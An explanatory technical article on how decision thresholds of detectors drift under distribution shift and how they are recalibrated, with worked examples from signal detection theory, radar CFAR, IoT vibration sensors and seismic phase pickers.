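# Why the decision thresholds of trained detectors drift, and how deployed detectors are recalibrated

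## What a decision threshold is and what moves the best one

A trained detector is a program that learns from examples to pick out some kind of event, such as an echo in a radar signal, an earthquake in a seismogram, a cancer on a mammogram, or an attempt to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules. A model gives each input a score, with higher scores for inputs that are more likely to be events, and the detector raises an alarm if the score is above a decision threshold. Training produces the model, but somebody chooses the threshold separately, using one particular set of data. The threshold can later stop working well even if the model hasn't changed, because background noise has increased, the sensor is new, or events have become weaker or rarer. The usual fix is threshold recalibration, which means resetting the threshold, or rescaling the scores and keeping the threshold fixed, without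 retraining the model.

The two steps are easy to confuse because software often combines them. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a documentation page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives the example that estimating the chance of rain is a statistical problem, while taking an umbrella is a decision. By default, the library's classifiers predict an event whenever its estimated probability exceeds 0.5. In the page's insurance example, the best threshold by the company's own measure of value was about 0.02.

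A detector scores nine short seismic recordings. Four contain an earthquake and score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The other five contain only background and score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.55, the detector catches three of the four earthquakes and raises one false alarm. Its sensitivity, the share of events that it detects, is 75%. Its false positive rate, the share of non-events that trigger an alarm, is 20%. Its specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate, is 80%. The sensitivity and false positive rate together are the detector's operating point. A threshold of 0.35 gives a different operating point on the same recordings, because the detector catches all four earthquakes but its false positive rate rises to 40%.

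The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC is also the chance that a random event scores higher than a random non-event, with ties counting half, which is how *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) defines it. In the example, the earthquake has the higher score in 17 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.85. A score that carries no information has an AUC of 0.5.

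Now suppose a technician replaces an amplifier and every score halves. The highest score is now 0.45, so at the old threshold of 0.55 the detector never raises an alarm. The AUC is still 0.85, because halving all the scores doesn't change their order. Lowering the threshold to 0.275 restores the old operating point exactly, which makes this the easiest case to repair.

### Two ways of choosing a threshold

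The first way starts from costs. It is simplest when the detector produces calibrated scores, meaning scores that work as probabilities: of the inputs scored 0.2, one in five is an event. Let a false alarm cost c_FP and a missed event c_FN. For an input with probability p of being an event, an alarm costs (1−p)·c_FP on average and silence costs p·c_FN. The cheaper choice is to raise the alarm when

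p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN),

which is the form of the rule in *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020). The threshold is 0.5 only if the two errors are equally bad. Stucchio, in a blog post on fraud and disease detection, works through a deliberately stark case: missing a disease kills the patient, and treating a healthy person kills 5% of the time. The threshold is then 0.05/1.05, so a doctor should treat anyone whose probability of being ill is above about 4.8%. (The post itself gives 5.26%, which is 0.05/0.95.)

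The logic goes back at least to Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which stressed that the action with the lowest expected cost can go against the most probable answer. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card transaction that is probably legitimate. Elkan also showed how easily people get the costs wrong. The cost table that came with a German credit dataset charges a bank 5 units for lending to a bad customer, 1 unit for refusing a good one and nothing for refusing a bad one. But refusing an applicant leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant was, so the last two entries should be equal. Whoever drew up the table had counted a lost opportunity as a cost when the bank refuses a good customer, but not in the other cells.

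Scores don't have to be calibrated everywhere to give the right decisions at one threshold. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that they only have to fall on the correct side of that threshold, and can otherwise be badly off. Nor is calibration enough to make scores useful. A forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but useless. Many detectors do not have calibrated scores. Elkan's example is the naive Bayes classifier, an old and simple method that tends to rank inputs correctly but usually gives probabilities that are too extreme. Elkan advises finding the working threshold by experiment in such cases.

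The second way ignores costs and starts from a limit on false alarms. Somebody decides what share of non-events may trigger one, say 1%, collects scores on non-events and puts the threshold at their 99th percentile. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 that, among all the rules that keep within such a limit, the one that detects the most events ranks inputs by how many times likelier they are among events than among non-events. The quantile rule is attractive in practice because it needs no events, no costs and no estimate of prevalence, the share of inputs that are events. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) uses it to warn of failure in a model that controls a robot from camera images, with the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from an undisturbed run. The paper notes that the false alarm rate on that same run is only a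 check on the arithmetic, since about 5% of the scores have to lie above their own 95th percentile.

(There are other criteria. Some fields pick the threshold that maximises F1, a single figure combining sensitivity with precision, the share of alarms that are real events.)

The accuracy of either kind of threshold depends on the sample used to set it. If a threshold is set on 1,000 non-events to allow a 1% false positive rate, only ten scores lie above it, and a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) therefore recommends a large held-out set and thresholds that include a statistical safety margin. Some studies use much smaller samples. The masked-face test in *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification* (2026) contains 47 genuine pairs from nine people,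 so a single extra match changes the sensitivity by two percentage points. Some of what looks like drift after deployment is probably sampling error in the original threshold.

### A model with numbers

A standard model from signal detection theory shows what moves each kind of threshold. Non-events have scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Events follow a normal distribution with the same σ and mean μ. So μ is the size of the event, σ is the noise, and μ/σ is the signal-to-noise ratio. Write π for prevalence. At a threshold t, the average cost per input is

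(1−π)·c_FP·P(non-event scores above t) + π·c_FN·P(event scores below t).

Raising t slightly saves some false alarms and adds some misses. At the cheapest threshold the two effects cancel, which happens where the event density divided by the non-event density equals (1−π)c_FP / (π c_FN). For two bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of that density ratio is (μt − μ²/2)/σ². Solving for t gives

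t* = μ/2 + (σ²/μ) · ln[(1−π)c_FP / (π c_FN)].

The first term is the midpoint between the two curves. The second moves the threshold up from the midpoint when non-events are common or false alarms are especially harmful, and down in the opposite cases. It moves the threshold further when the curves overlap more. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, use the same formula, in other notation, for human listeners, who should give base rates and payoffs more weight when the evidence is less reliable. They also reanalysed an experiment that paid four times as much for recognising a high tone as for a low one. The best criterion was 0.4 standard deviations from the midpoint, but the average listener without anxiety or low mood had moved only 0.13. People who set thresholds by feel seem to adjust them in the right direction but not far enough.

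The best threshold depends on the logarithm of the costs, so doubling the cost of a false alarm raises the threshold as much as halving the cost lowers it. Adding a fixed amount to the cost shifts the threshold by a different distance than subtracting it does, as Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) found in a worked example about a commuter choosing between bicycle and car in uncertain weather.

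When noise increases, the budget rule requires a higher threshold. Let μ = 3 and σ = 1, and set the threshold by the budget rule at 2.33. The false positive rate is then 1% and the sensitivity 75%. If the noise doubles to σ = 2 and the threshold stays at 2.33, the false positive rate climbs to about 12% and sensitivity drops to 63%. Returning to a 1% false positive rate requires a threshold of 4.65, because the 99th percentile of the non-event scores has doubled along with the noise. That threshold is well above the average event score, so sensitivity falls to about 20%.

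The least-cost threshold reacts to noise in its own way. If the costs are equal and half of all inputs are events, the logarithm is zero and t* stays at 1.5 however loud the noise gets. At a prevalence of 1%, t* goes from about 3.0 to 7.6, where the detector catches roughly one event in a hundred. With evidence this poor and events this rare, the cheapest policy is very nearly to switch the thing off. (An operator who finds that absurd has learned something about the assumption of equal costs.)

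Smaller events lower the best threshold when events are common, but can raise it when they are rare. With σ = 1 and equal costs, suppose the events shrink from μ = 3 to μ = 2. If events are half of the inputs, t* falls from 1.5 to 1.0. If they are 1% of the inputs, t* rises from about 3.0 to 3.3.

When events become fainter, two effects move the best threshold in opposite directions. The midpoint between the curves moves down by half a unit, which lowers the threshold. The curves also overlap more, so a given score is weaker evidence of an event, and it takes a higher score to outweigh the prior odds against one. With balanced classes the prior odds are even, and only the midpoint matters. At 1% prevalence the odds are 99 to 1 against an event, and the second effect is larger, so the best threshold rises. For this particular shrinkage, the two effects cancel at a prevalence of about 4.7%.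 Anyone who resets a threshold because events have become fainter therefore needs to know how common events are, or at least whether their prevalence is above or below that break-even point.

Resetting the threshold also helps very little when events are rare. On 10,000 inputs containing 100 events, the original detector made about 63 errors, counting misses and false alarms together. After the events shrink, it makes about 97 errors with the old threshold and about 95 with the new, optimal one. A detector that never raised an alarm would make 100.

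In the same model, a calibrated score stops being calibrated when prevalence or noise changes. At μ = 3 and σ = 1, an input with a raw score of 3.03 has a 99% chance of being an event if half of all inputs are events. At a prevalence of 1%, the chance is 50%. If half of all inputs are events but the noise doubles to σ = 2, it is 76%. A table that converts raw scores into probabilities is therefore valid for only one prevalence and one noise level, and a cost-based threshold on those probabilities is reliable only under the same conditions.

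### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to set the threshold and the data to which it is now applied. The table below shows five such shifts in the Gaussian model, each starting from μ = 3, σ = 1, equal costs and a prevalence of 1%.

| Change | Threshold for a 1% false positive rate | Least-cost threshold | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 3.03 | 0.98 |
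| New equipment halves every score | 1.16 | 1.52 | 0.98 |
| Noise doubles | 4.65 | 7.63 | 0.86 |
| Prevalence rises to 10% | 2.33 | 2.23 | 0.98 |
| Events shrink to μ = 2 | 2.33 | 3.30 | 0.92 |
| Non-events move up to a mean of 1 | 3.33 | 4.30 | 0.92 |

The budget threshold moves only when the non-event scores move. When the event scores fall, a threshold of 2.33 still gives a 1% false-alarm rate, but sensitivity drops from 75% to 37%. An operator who monitors only false alarms would not notice the drop.

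A change in prevalence is just as hard to notice. Stucchio's blog post describes a fraud detector that worked so well that the fraudsters gave up. To illustrate with invented numbers, fraud might fall from 10% of transactions to 1% while the detector still flags half of the fraudulent transactions and 5.5% of the honest ones. Precision would fall from 50% to 8%, because honest transactions would now supply nearly all of the alarms. The threshold would still be right if its owner had chosen it to limit the false positive rate, but it would be too low if the owner had chosen it to minimize cost.

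In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) sort shifts by cause, which matters because the remedies differ. A change of scanner, resolution or protocol is an acquisition shift, and hospitals usually respond by aligning and normalising the images. For a prevalence shift, a short formula adjusts calibrated scores, provided that someone knows the new prevalence. If the disease itself looks different in the new population, Castro and colleagues see no correction without strong assumptions about how it differs. They also consider the case where the people who label the data follow a different policy or have less experience, which changes the measured error rates even though the scores stay the same.

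The same split between events and non-events appears outside medicine. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (Yang, Goenawan and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the events change, because new image generators produce new kinds of fakes while real photographs stay much the same. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) focuses on the non-events for jailbreak detectors, which look for attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules. Developers set the threshold on curated, harmless prompts, which differ from what real users write.

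Yang and colleagues also give a formula that shows how much moving the threshold can accomplish. On the log-odds scale, the distance between the old decision boundary and the best new one is the sum of two parts. One comes from prevalence and is the same for every input. The other reflects how much more or less typical of events or non-events an input has become, so it varies from input to input. Moving the threshold removes the constant part exactly, but removes the varying part only to the extent that it is also roughly constant. Proposals to repair a detector by changing only its threshold rely heavily on this condition, which Yang and colleagues assume holds for fakes from a new generator.

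Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but any given input is as likely to be an event as before. Tasche calls this shift "rather benign" because the classifier's probabilities stay correct, and a least-cost threshold on them stays correct too. But the false positive rate can still exceed its budget. If a clinic starts to see more ambiguous patients, more of the healthy ones will have scores near the threshold, and the false positive rate will rise even though each score is still correct.

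Real changes usually occur together. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model that is trained on high-resolution scans of mostly younger men, then used with ordinary scanners in a clinic with older patients. Image quality and age change together, and the model may have learned that image quality predicts cancer. The size of a visible change is also a poor guide to how much it harms a model. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a failure that erases a group of input columns might barely affect a model, while a short delay in updating another column can greatly worsen its performance.

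The usual monitoring can miss a change in prevalence. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested decision systems built from language models, and every monitor that tracked the model's confidence or its internal representation of the inputs missed such a change. A chi-squared test on how often the system made each decision caught it in 95–99% of cases.

### A misplaced threshold and a lost ranking

The amplifier that halved every score caused a threshold failure. The ranking was intact but the threshold was in the wrong place, so resetting it fixes the problem. In a ranking failure, events and non-events have become harder to tell apart, and no threshold will restore the old operating point. Rescaling the scores does not help either, because any rescaling that keeps them in order leaves the AUC unchanged.

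Doubling the noise in the Gaussian model both misplaces the threshold and worsens the ranking, and the two effects can be roughly separated. The misplaced threshold raises the false positive rate from 1% to 12%, and moving it to 4.65 brings the rate back to 1%. Sensitivity at that rate still falls from 75% to 20%, because the ranking is worse. The AUC understates this loss. It falls from 0.98 to 0.86, which many developers would accept, while the detector loses nearly three quarters of its detections at the one false positive rate its operator cares about. The study of occluded faces also shows that a higher AUC does not guarantee good performance under a strict limit on false acceptances. It is safer to compare sensitivity before and after the change at a fixed false positive rate, resetting the threshold each time.

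People do mistake a poorly placed threshold for a worse model. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), the new population in a diabetes dataset had a higher prevalence than the original one. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, one method appeared to beat the baseline by 0.089 in F1, with a confidence interval well above zero. The advantage disappeared when the baseline's threshold was chosen on the original data, because it had come from a better-placed threshold rather than a better model.

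Ranking failures are just as easy to produce. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) degrades the inputs to a model that classifies images pixel by pixel. Slight noise and blur cut the AUC from 0.965 to 0.840, and stronger noise and blur, together with a fourfold loss of resolution, cut it to 0.758. No choice of threshold makes up for that. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) finds both ranking and threshold failures among classifiers of malicious prompts. On datasets that the classifier had not seen in training, the AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. The threshold with the best F1 over all of these datasets together was 0.01, far from the default of 0.5. Keeping the default lowered F1 by 17 percentage points on the dataset with the lowest AUC and by less than one point on two others, so the size of the threshold error also depended on where the prompts came from.

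### Why a trained network has no such formula

In the Gaussian model, anyone who knows the new noise level can calculate the new threshold. The calculation assumes we know how noise in the input becomes noise in the score, which is often reasonable for a simple sensor. But a neural network passes the input through many layers trained on clean or moderately noisy examples, so noisier inputs do not necessarily produce scores that follow a wider bell curve.

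In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on data that differed more and more from the training set. They measured the difference by how well a second, small model could tell the two sets apart. As the difference grew, the networks' outputs moved closer to a constant, the best single prediction a network could make without using the input. For a classifier, this constant is the frequency of each class in the training data.

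They traced the effect in two smaller networks, using rotated and noisy images. In the later layers, the internal signal from unfamiliar inputs overlaps less with the directions the weights respond to, so it shrinks as it passes through. The fixed offsets that the network adds at every layer then dominate the result, and in a trained network those offsets add up to roughly the constant prediction. So noise can bring the scores of events and non-events closer together, whereas in the Gaussian model both sets of scores spread out.

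The same noise can therefore cause either false alarms or missed events, depending on the threshold. If a detector saw equal numbers of events and non-events in training, its scores would drift towards 0.5 on very noisy input. It would then raise an alarm at almost everything with a threshold of 0.4, and raise no alarms with a threshold of 0.6. If events had made up 1% of its training data, its scores would drift towards 0.01, and it would raise no alarms at nearly any threshold.

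Kang and colleagues found exceptions to this pattern, including inputs that an adversary had designed to fool the network, and they say they cannot yet characterise when the reversion occurs or how far it goes. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that it depends on the architecture. Some networks extend their last linear trend, so their outputs move towards extreme values, while others have bounded outputs or normalising layers and fall back to the constant. According to the paper, the fallback is in some respect more dangerous, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling score than an absurd one. An operator can therefore reset the Gaussian detector knowing only that the noise has doubled, but has to run the network on the noisier data and look at the scores.

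## Radar receivers and sensor triggers when the noise power changes

Constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection, a family of methods used in radar, is the oldest deployed way of handling changing noise. A radar sends a pulse and sorts the returning signal into cells, one for each small interval of distance. A cell's score is the power received in it, and an event is an echo from a target such as an aircraft. The rest of the received power is receiver noise or clutter, meaning unwanted echoes from rain, ground and waves.

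The noise in a cell has two independent, normally distributed components. The power is the sum of their squares, so it follows an exponential distribution. If the mean noise power is μ, the chance that noise alone exceeds a threshold x is e^(−x/μ). For one false alarm in a million, the threshold has to be μ ln(10⁶), or about 13.8μ.

If the noise power doubles and the threshold stays fixed, the threshold is only 6.9 times the new mean, and the false positive rate rises to the square root of its old value, from one in a million to one in a thousand. A radar that checks a million cells a second would go from one false alarm a second to a thousand. Purdue University's lecture slides *Constant False Alarm Rate (CFAR) Detection* give the general rule that the actual rate is the intended rate raised to the power μ_assumed/μ_true, the ratio of the assumed mean noise power to the true one. In Levanon's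 *Constant False Alarm Rate (CFAR)*, the noise amplitude doubles, which quadruples the power and raises the rate from 1 in 100,000 to 5.6%. These increases are much larger than in the Gaussian example of the previous section, where the threshold was less far out in the tail.

Noise can also fall, and a threshold that is too high for the current noise misses targets. According to TU Berlin's *CFAR Detection*, receiver noise drifts with temperature and clutter varies with the direction of the beam. For example, a target's echo might have the same kind of random fluctuations as the noise, with an average power 20 times that of the original noise. If the noise halves, the old threshold detects the target 51% of the time. Resetting the threshold to restore the original false-alarm rate of one in a million would raise this to 71%.

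### Cell-averaging CFAR

H. M. Finn and R. S. Johnson published the basic method in the September issue of RCA Review (1968). For each cell, the receiver calculates a new threshold from the cells around it:

1. It skips a few guard cells on either side of the cell under test.
2. It averages the power in N reference cells beyond them, usually half on each side.
3. It multiplies this average by a constant α to get the threshold.
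4. It raises an alarm if the power in the cell under test is above the threshold.

The guard cells prevent self-masking. A large target extends over several cells, and a strong echo spills into neighboring cells. If those cells counted as background, the target's own echo would raise the threshold and could prevent its detection. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025), which applies the method to a map of distance and speed, uses 25 guard cells and 56 reference cells.

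The constant α follows from the exponential distribution. If the reference cells happen to average Z, noise in the cell under test exceeds the threshold with probability e^(−αZ/μ). Averaging this over all the values that Z can take gives

P = (1 + α/N)^(−N), and so α = N(P^(−1/N) − 1).

The noise power μ has dropped out. Whatever it is, the false positive rate is P, which is where the method gets its name.

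For N = 16 and P = 10⁻⁶, P^(−1/N) is 10^0.375, or 2.371, and α is 16 × 1.371 = 21.9. If the noise power were known, the multiplier would be only 13.8. It has to be larger when the noise power is estimated because an average of 16 exponential values has a standard deviation of 25% of its mean, so the estimate is often too low. The false positive rate rises steeply as the threshold falls below the right value, so low estimates add far more false positives than high estimates remove. With α = 13.8 and 16 reference cells, the actual rate would be about 47 in a million.

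The higher multiplier reduces sensitivity. If the noise power were known, the receiver would detect the target with 20 times that power 52% of the time. Cell averaging detects it 36% of the time with 16 reference cells and 48% with 64. Adding cells helps only if the noise power is the same in all of them, and it usually varies over longer distances.

A correct threshold does not make a weak echo easier to detect. If the noise power doubles for the same target, cell averaging keeps the false positive rate at one in a million, but sensitivity falls from 36% to 15%. The operator has in effect chosen to accept more missed targets and no increase in false alarms.

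For air traffic control, that was a good bargain. Cartledge (1977) reported from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that a processor with adaptive thresholds had excellent detection performance in rain and ground clutter and kept false alarms fully under control. (The processor also separated echoes by their speed, so the threshold doesn't deserve all of the credit.)

### Neighbouring targets and the edge of the rain

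Cell averaging fails when the reference cells are a poor sample of the noise in the cell under test, for example because one of them contains a second target. With N = 16 and a false-alarm rate of one in a million, α/N is 1.37, so each reference cell adds 1.37 times its own power to the threshold. If two equally strong targets lie in each other's reference cells, both thresholds are higher than the echoes, and the radar misses both targets however strong they are. It can detect them only if α/N is below 1, which takes at least 20 reference cells. Even with 32, each echo has to be about 36 times the noise power, compared with 17 for a target on its own.

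Rohling (1983), in *Radar CFAR Thresholding in Clutter and Multiple Target Situations*, found that closely spaced targets also mask each other in a variant that averages the two sides of the window separately and uses the greater average. When the echoes differ in strength, the weaker one usually goes undetected. In an example in the Purdue slides, the detector finds only one of three targets that are close together.

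The other cause is a clutter edge, such as the boundary of a rain shower. Suppose the rain returns ten times the power of the clear air beside it, and eight of the 16 reference cells lie on each side of the boundary. For a cell just inside the rain, the clear-air cells lower the average, and the false positive rate rises from one in a million to about one in 2,800. For a cell just outside, the rain cells raise the average to 5.5 times the correct value, and sensitivity to the example target drops from 36% to 1%.

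Using the greater of the two half-window averages reduces the false alarms at edges, but makes masking worse. Using the smaller does the reverse.

Rohling proposed replacing the average with a ranked value. Ordered-statistic CFAR sorts the reference cells by power and multiplies the k-th smallest by its own scaling constant. Rohling recommended a k of about three quarters of N. With N = 16 and k = 12, a second target in the window takes one of the top ranks, so the detector picks a slightly higher noise value. This raises the threshold by 14% on average, no matter how strong the second target is. The method can tolerate fewer than N − k such cells, which means at most three in this example.

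In uniform noise, ranking wastes some information. Rohling put the resulting loss at 0.93 decibels for 16 cells, which means a threshold about 24% higher on average. But stray echoes do less harm to a ranking detector, so it can use a longer window. With 32 cells, its average threshold is lower than that of cell averaging with 16.

OS-CFAR handles clutter edges less well than the early literature suggests. Rohling described its simulated response at edges as almost ideal, and Purdue University's *Order-Statistic CFAR (OS-CFAR)* rates it "good" there. But in the rain example above, with k = 12, the exponential model gives roughly one false alarm per 1,000 tests just inside the rain, which is worse than plain averaging. This happens because the twelfth smallest of the 16 values is only about the fourth smallest of the eight rain cells, well below the value it would have in uniform rain. A higher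 k reduces these false alarms but makes the method tolerate fewer stray targets.

### A frozen autoencoder in drifting noise

A small sensor that detects intruders has a single stream of readings and no neighbouring cells, so an adaptive threshold has to use recent readings as its reference. Makovetskyi and Thomsen (2026), in *Edge Triggering in IoT Mesh Networks*, compared seven trigger algorithms for such sensors, including a neural network, and simulated six of them.

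The simulated network had 200 sensors and ran for 24 hours. Each sensor took 100 readings a second and grouped them into frames of 1.28 seconds, giving 13.5 million frames in total. There were 4,789 events, each a five-second vibration at 1–5 Hz. The background combined random noise, 60 Hz hum from the electricity supply and bursts from digital circuits. Its power rose and fell by 6 decibels every hour, so it ranged from a quarter to four times its starting value.

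The neural network was an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then approximately reconstructs it. This one compressed the 128 readings in each frame into eight numbers. It was trained only on noise at the starting power, so a large reconstruction error was supposed to indicate an event. Each frame's score was its mean squared reconstruction error, and the threshold was the 99th percentile of the scores on separate noise-only frames. The network and the threshold then stayed fixed.

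| Score | Threshold | Sensitivity | False alarms | Share of all frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder error | Frozen at the 99th percentile | 99.7% | 5,465,607 | 40% |
| Strength at 1–5 Hz | Frozen at the mean plus three standard deviations | 100% | 399,822 | 3% |
| Peak reading | Six times a running average | 73.4% | 919,842 | 7% |
| Total energy | Six times a running average | 100% | 13,387,930 | 99% |
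| Strength at 1–5 Hz, averaged over three frames | Six times a running average that pauses during events | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Change since the last transmitted reading | Fixed | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The autoencoder was meant to raise false alarms on 1% of frames but raised them on 40%. This is probably because random noise can't be compressed into eight numbers, so the error grows in proportion to the noise power, and the threshold was only about 30% above the average error at the starting power. On those assumptions, the noise is strong enough to trigger the alarm for about 44% of each hourly cycle, close to the 40% in the simulation. Makovetskyi and Thomsen write that the quiet phases also caused false alarms, but weaker noise should normally produce a smaller squared error.

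If that explanation is right, the failure came largely from the threshold, and a simple repair could have been to divide each error by the median of the sensor's recent errors. Makovetskyi and Thomsen discuss only retraining, which they rightly consider too demanding for the chip, and never tried the autoencoder with an adaptive threshold. So the comparison can't show how much of the failure came from the learned score and how much from the fixed threshold.

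The adaptive rules produced anywhere from zero to 13.4 million false alarms. The rule based on peak readings followed the combined level of hum, bursts and noise instead of the noise in the event band, and it missed a quarter of the events. An adaptive threshold helps only if it follows the part of the background that interferes with detecting the events.

The total-energy figure, which has the rule firing on 99% of frames, is not believable. The rule fires when the energy reaches six times its running average. If the noise only drifts up and down, that average cannot stay below one sixth of nearly every value that goes into it. The simulation of the rule most likely contains an error, so the result should not count against adaptive thresholds.

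The winning rule, designed by Makovetskyi and Thomsen, uses only the event band and requires the signal to last for several frames. Its running average moves 63% of the way to a new noise level in 82 seconds and lags by less than 1 decibel at the steepest point of the simulated drift. The average stops updating whenever the signal reaches 80% of the threshold, so that an event cannot raise its own threshold. Guard cells serve the same purpose in radar. But if the noise amplitude suddenly rose more than sixfold and stayed there, the average would stop updating and the alarm would continue until somebody reset it.

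The simulation contained no such jump and no faint events. Every event had a signal-to-noise ratio of 18 decibels, above the 15.6 that the winning rule needs. The perfect score therefore comes from conditions that suited the rule. Makovetskyi and Thomsen report that on real hardware this version of the rule starts to produce false alarms over longer periods. A version that uses medians instead of averages does better, but they left it out of the simulation.

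### Which assumptions a learned score breaks

CFAR can set a threshold for a one-in-a-million false-alarm probability from 16 reference cells because it assumes that the noise has a known shape and that only its scale changes. It also assumes that the reference cells contain no events and have the same noise as the cell under test.

The CFAR formula can fail to give the intended false-alarm rate even without a neural network. Makovetskyi and Thomsen (2026), in *Restoring CFAR Validity for Single-Channel IoT Sensor Streams*, tested cell-averaging and ordered-statistic CFAR on simulated sensors, with the previous 32 frames as reference cells. The score was a frame's total energy, the sum of 128 squared readings. The textbook multiplier assumes that scores follow an exponential distribution, but this sum follows a bell curve with a standard deviation only an eighth of its mean. The multiplier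 for one false alarm in a thousand, 7.71, therefore put the threshold about 54 standard deviations above the mean, too high for random noise to reach.

Both detectors still caught every event, but fewer than 3% of their detections were free of false alarms. Hum and electrical bursts crossed the threshold so often that each sensor produced 42.7 clusters of false alarms an hour with cell averaging and 36.8 with ranking. The false positive rate that the operator set should have given each sensor about three false alarms an hour.

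The paper's remedy is to split each frame into frequencies, which is sound because the noise power at a single frequency is again exponentially distributed. But the paper also presents its multiplier of 6 as close to the textbook value of 6.91, and the two aren't comparable, since the 6 applies to amplitude and the 6.91 to power. Six times the median amplitude corresponds to a power about 25 times the mean, and the rule unsurprisingly had no false alarms, because random noise exceeds that level roughly once in 70 billion tries.

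Learned scores violate the assumption about shape even more, because louder noise can change the shape of a network's score distribution as well as its scale. The quantile rule from the previous section can replace a formula. *Background-Guided Training of Intelligent Radar Target Detectors Under Incomplete Label Supervision* (2026) uses this rule to evaluate learned radar detectors on sea clutter. The paper excludes the targets and the cells around them, then sets the threshold from the remaining background scores, in one example for a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

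This method makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but at such a low false-alarm rate, even a million background scores include only ten above the threshold. By the time a radar has collected a million scores, the rain may have moved. The evaluation also uses the targets' locations, which an operator doesn't know.

Another approach is to design the score so that a fixed threshold gives a constant false alarm rate. *Learning to Detect with Constant False Alarm Rate* (2022) starts from a classical score for detecting a constant signal in noise of unknown strength, the square of the sum of the readings divided by the sum of their squares. Doubling every reading multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by four, so the score stays the same and one threshold works at every noise level.

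A network has no such symmetry unless its designers impose it. *CFARnet* (2022) draws many noise settings during training, generates several noise samples for each, and penalises the network when the distribution of its scores differs between settings. The paper then compares sensitivity while requiring the false positive rate to stay at or below 1% at every noise setting, which is a demanding test for a detector with one fixed threshold. The penalty covers only the simulated settings, so a kind of clutter missing from the simulation can still shift the scores.

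The case for learning the background is strongest where CFAR's assumptions fail. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026) argues that classical adaptive detectors can't control their false-alarm rate when they have too few reference samples or when those samples contain targets. It proposes a type of autoencoder that learns the clutter from target-free recordings. The training recordings must then be clean, rather than the neighbouring cells, and recordings from one sea state may be a poor reference for the next. The frozen autoencoder in the sensor study was trained on perfectly clean data and failed because the noise had changed since.

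A learned detector can also start to miss more targets, and measuring that loss normally requires echoes from known targets. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tries to estimate the loss from unlabelled echoes alone. According to the paper, detectors with the same architecture and training data may make the same mistakes when conditions change, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

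## Earthquake detectors across regions, noise levels and magnitudes

The classical earthquake trigger resembles an adaptive radar threshold. It divides the average energy over a short window by the average over a longer one, and declares an arrival when the ratio exceeds a threshold. Louder background noise raises both averages, so one threshold works at many noise levels. The trigger performs poorly on S waves, the slower of an earthquake's two main kinds of wave, because they arrive while the ground is still shaking from the faster P waves. Neural networks called phase pickers do better. They mark when each P or S wave reaches a station, and seismologists call each mark a pick.

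### From seismogram to pick

*PhaseNet* (Zhu and Beroza, 2018) introduced one of the most widely used pickers. The network reads 30 seconds of ground motion, recorded in three directions at 100 readings a second. For each time point, it outputs scores for a P arrival, an S arrival and noise, which add up to one. The P score stays near zero and rises to a peak where the network finds a P arrival. If the peak is higher than the threshold, the software records a pick at the time of the peak.

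Zhu and Beroza used a threshold of 0.5, and other groups run their network at 0.3 or 0.7. EQTransformer, a larger picker, processes 60 seconds of data at a time and outputs a separate trace that indicates whether an earthquake is under way.

Zhu and Beroza wrote that tuning the threshold could improve PhaseNet's results, but not by much. Their test recordings came from the same Northern Californian data as the training set, and each contained a known earthquake, so there was little difference between the two sets that could shift the best threshold.

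If an amplifier halved every reading, PhaseNet's scores wouldn't change, because the software divides each component of the recording by its own standard deviation. This step protects PhaseNet from one common cause of drift, but it can also hide small earthquakes. A large earthquake raises the standard deviation of the whole window, which shrinks any weaker arrival in it. Lim, Lapins and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning phase pickers*, suspect this is why PhaseNet missed small aftershocks following the largest event at a British shale gas site.

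The height of a peak depends partly on how precisely analysts can time the arrival, even though it looks like a probability. PhaseNet's training target is a bell-shaped bump of height one, centred on the analyst's pick, with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. In *Recovering Sub-threshold S-wave Arrivals in Deep Learning Phase Pickers*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained the network on Italian data and found that many S-wave peaks stayed near 0.5, below the 0.7 threshold they used, although many of these peaks were within 0.1 seconds of the analyst's pick.

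They blame a training loss that treats every time point separately. Under such a loss, the best prediction at each point is the average of all the bumps that could belong there. If analysts' picks for similar arrivals scatter with a standard deviation of τ seconds, the average bump has a height of

0.1 / √(0.1² + τ²).

A scatter of 0.1 seconds lowers the peak to 0.71, and a scatter of 0.17 seconds lowers it to 0.5, even if everyone agrees that a wave arrived. S waves from distant earthquakes have blurred onsets, so their peaks are especially likely to fall below the threshold.

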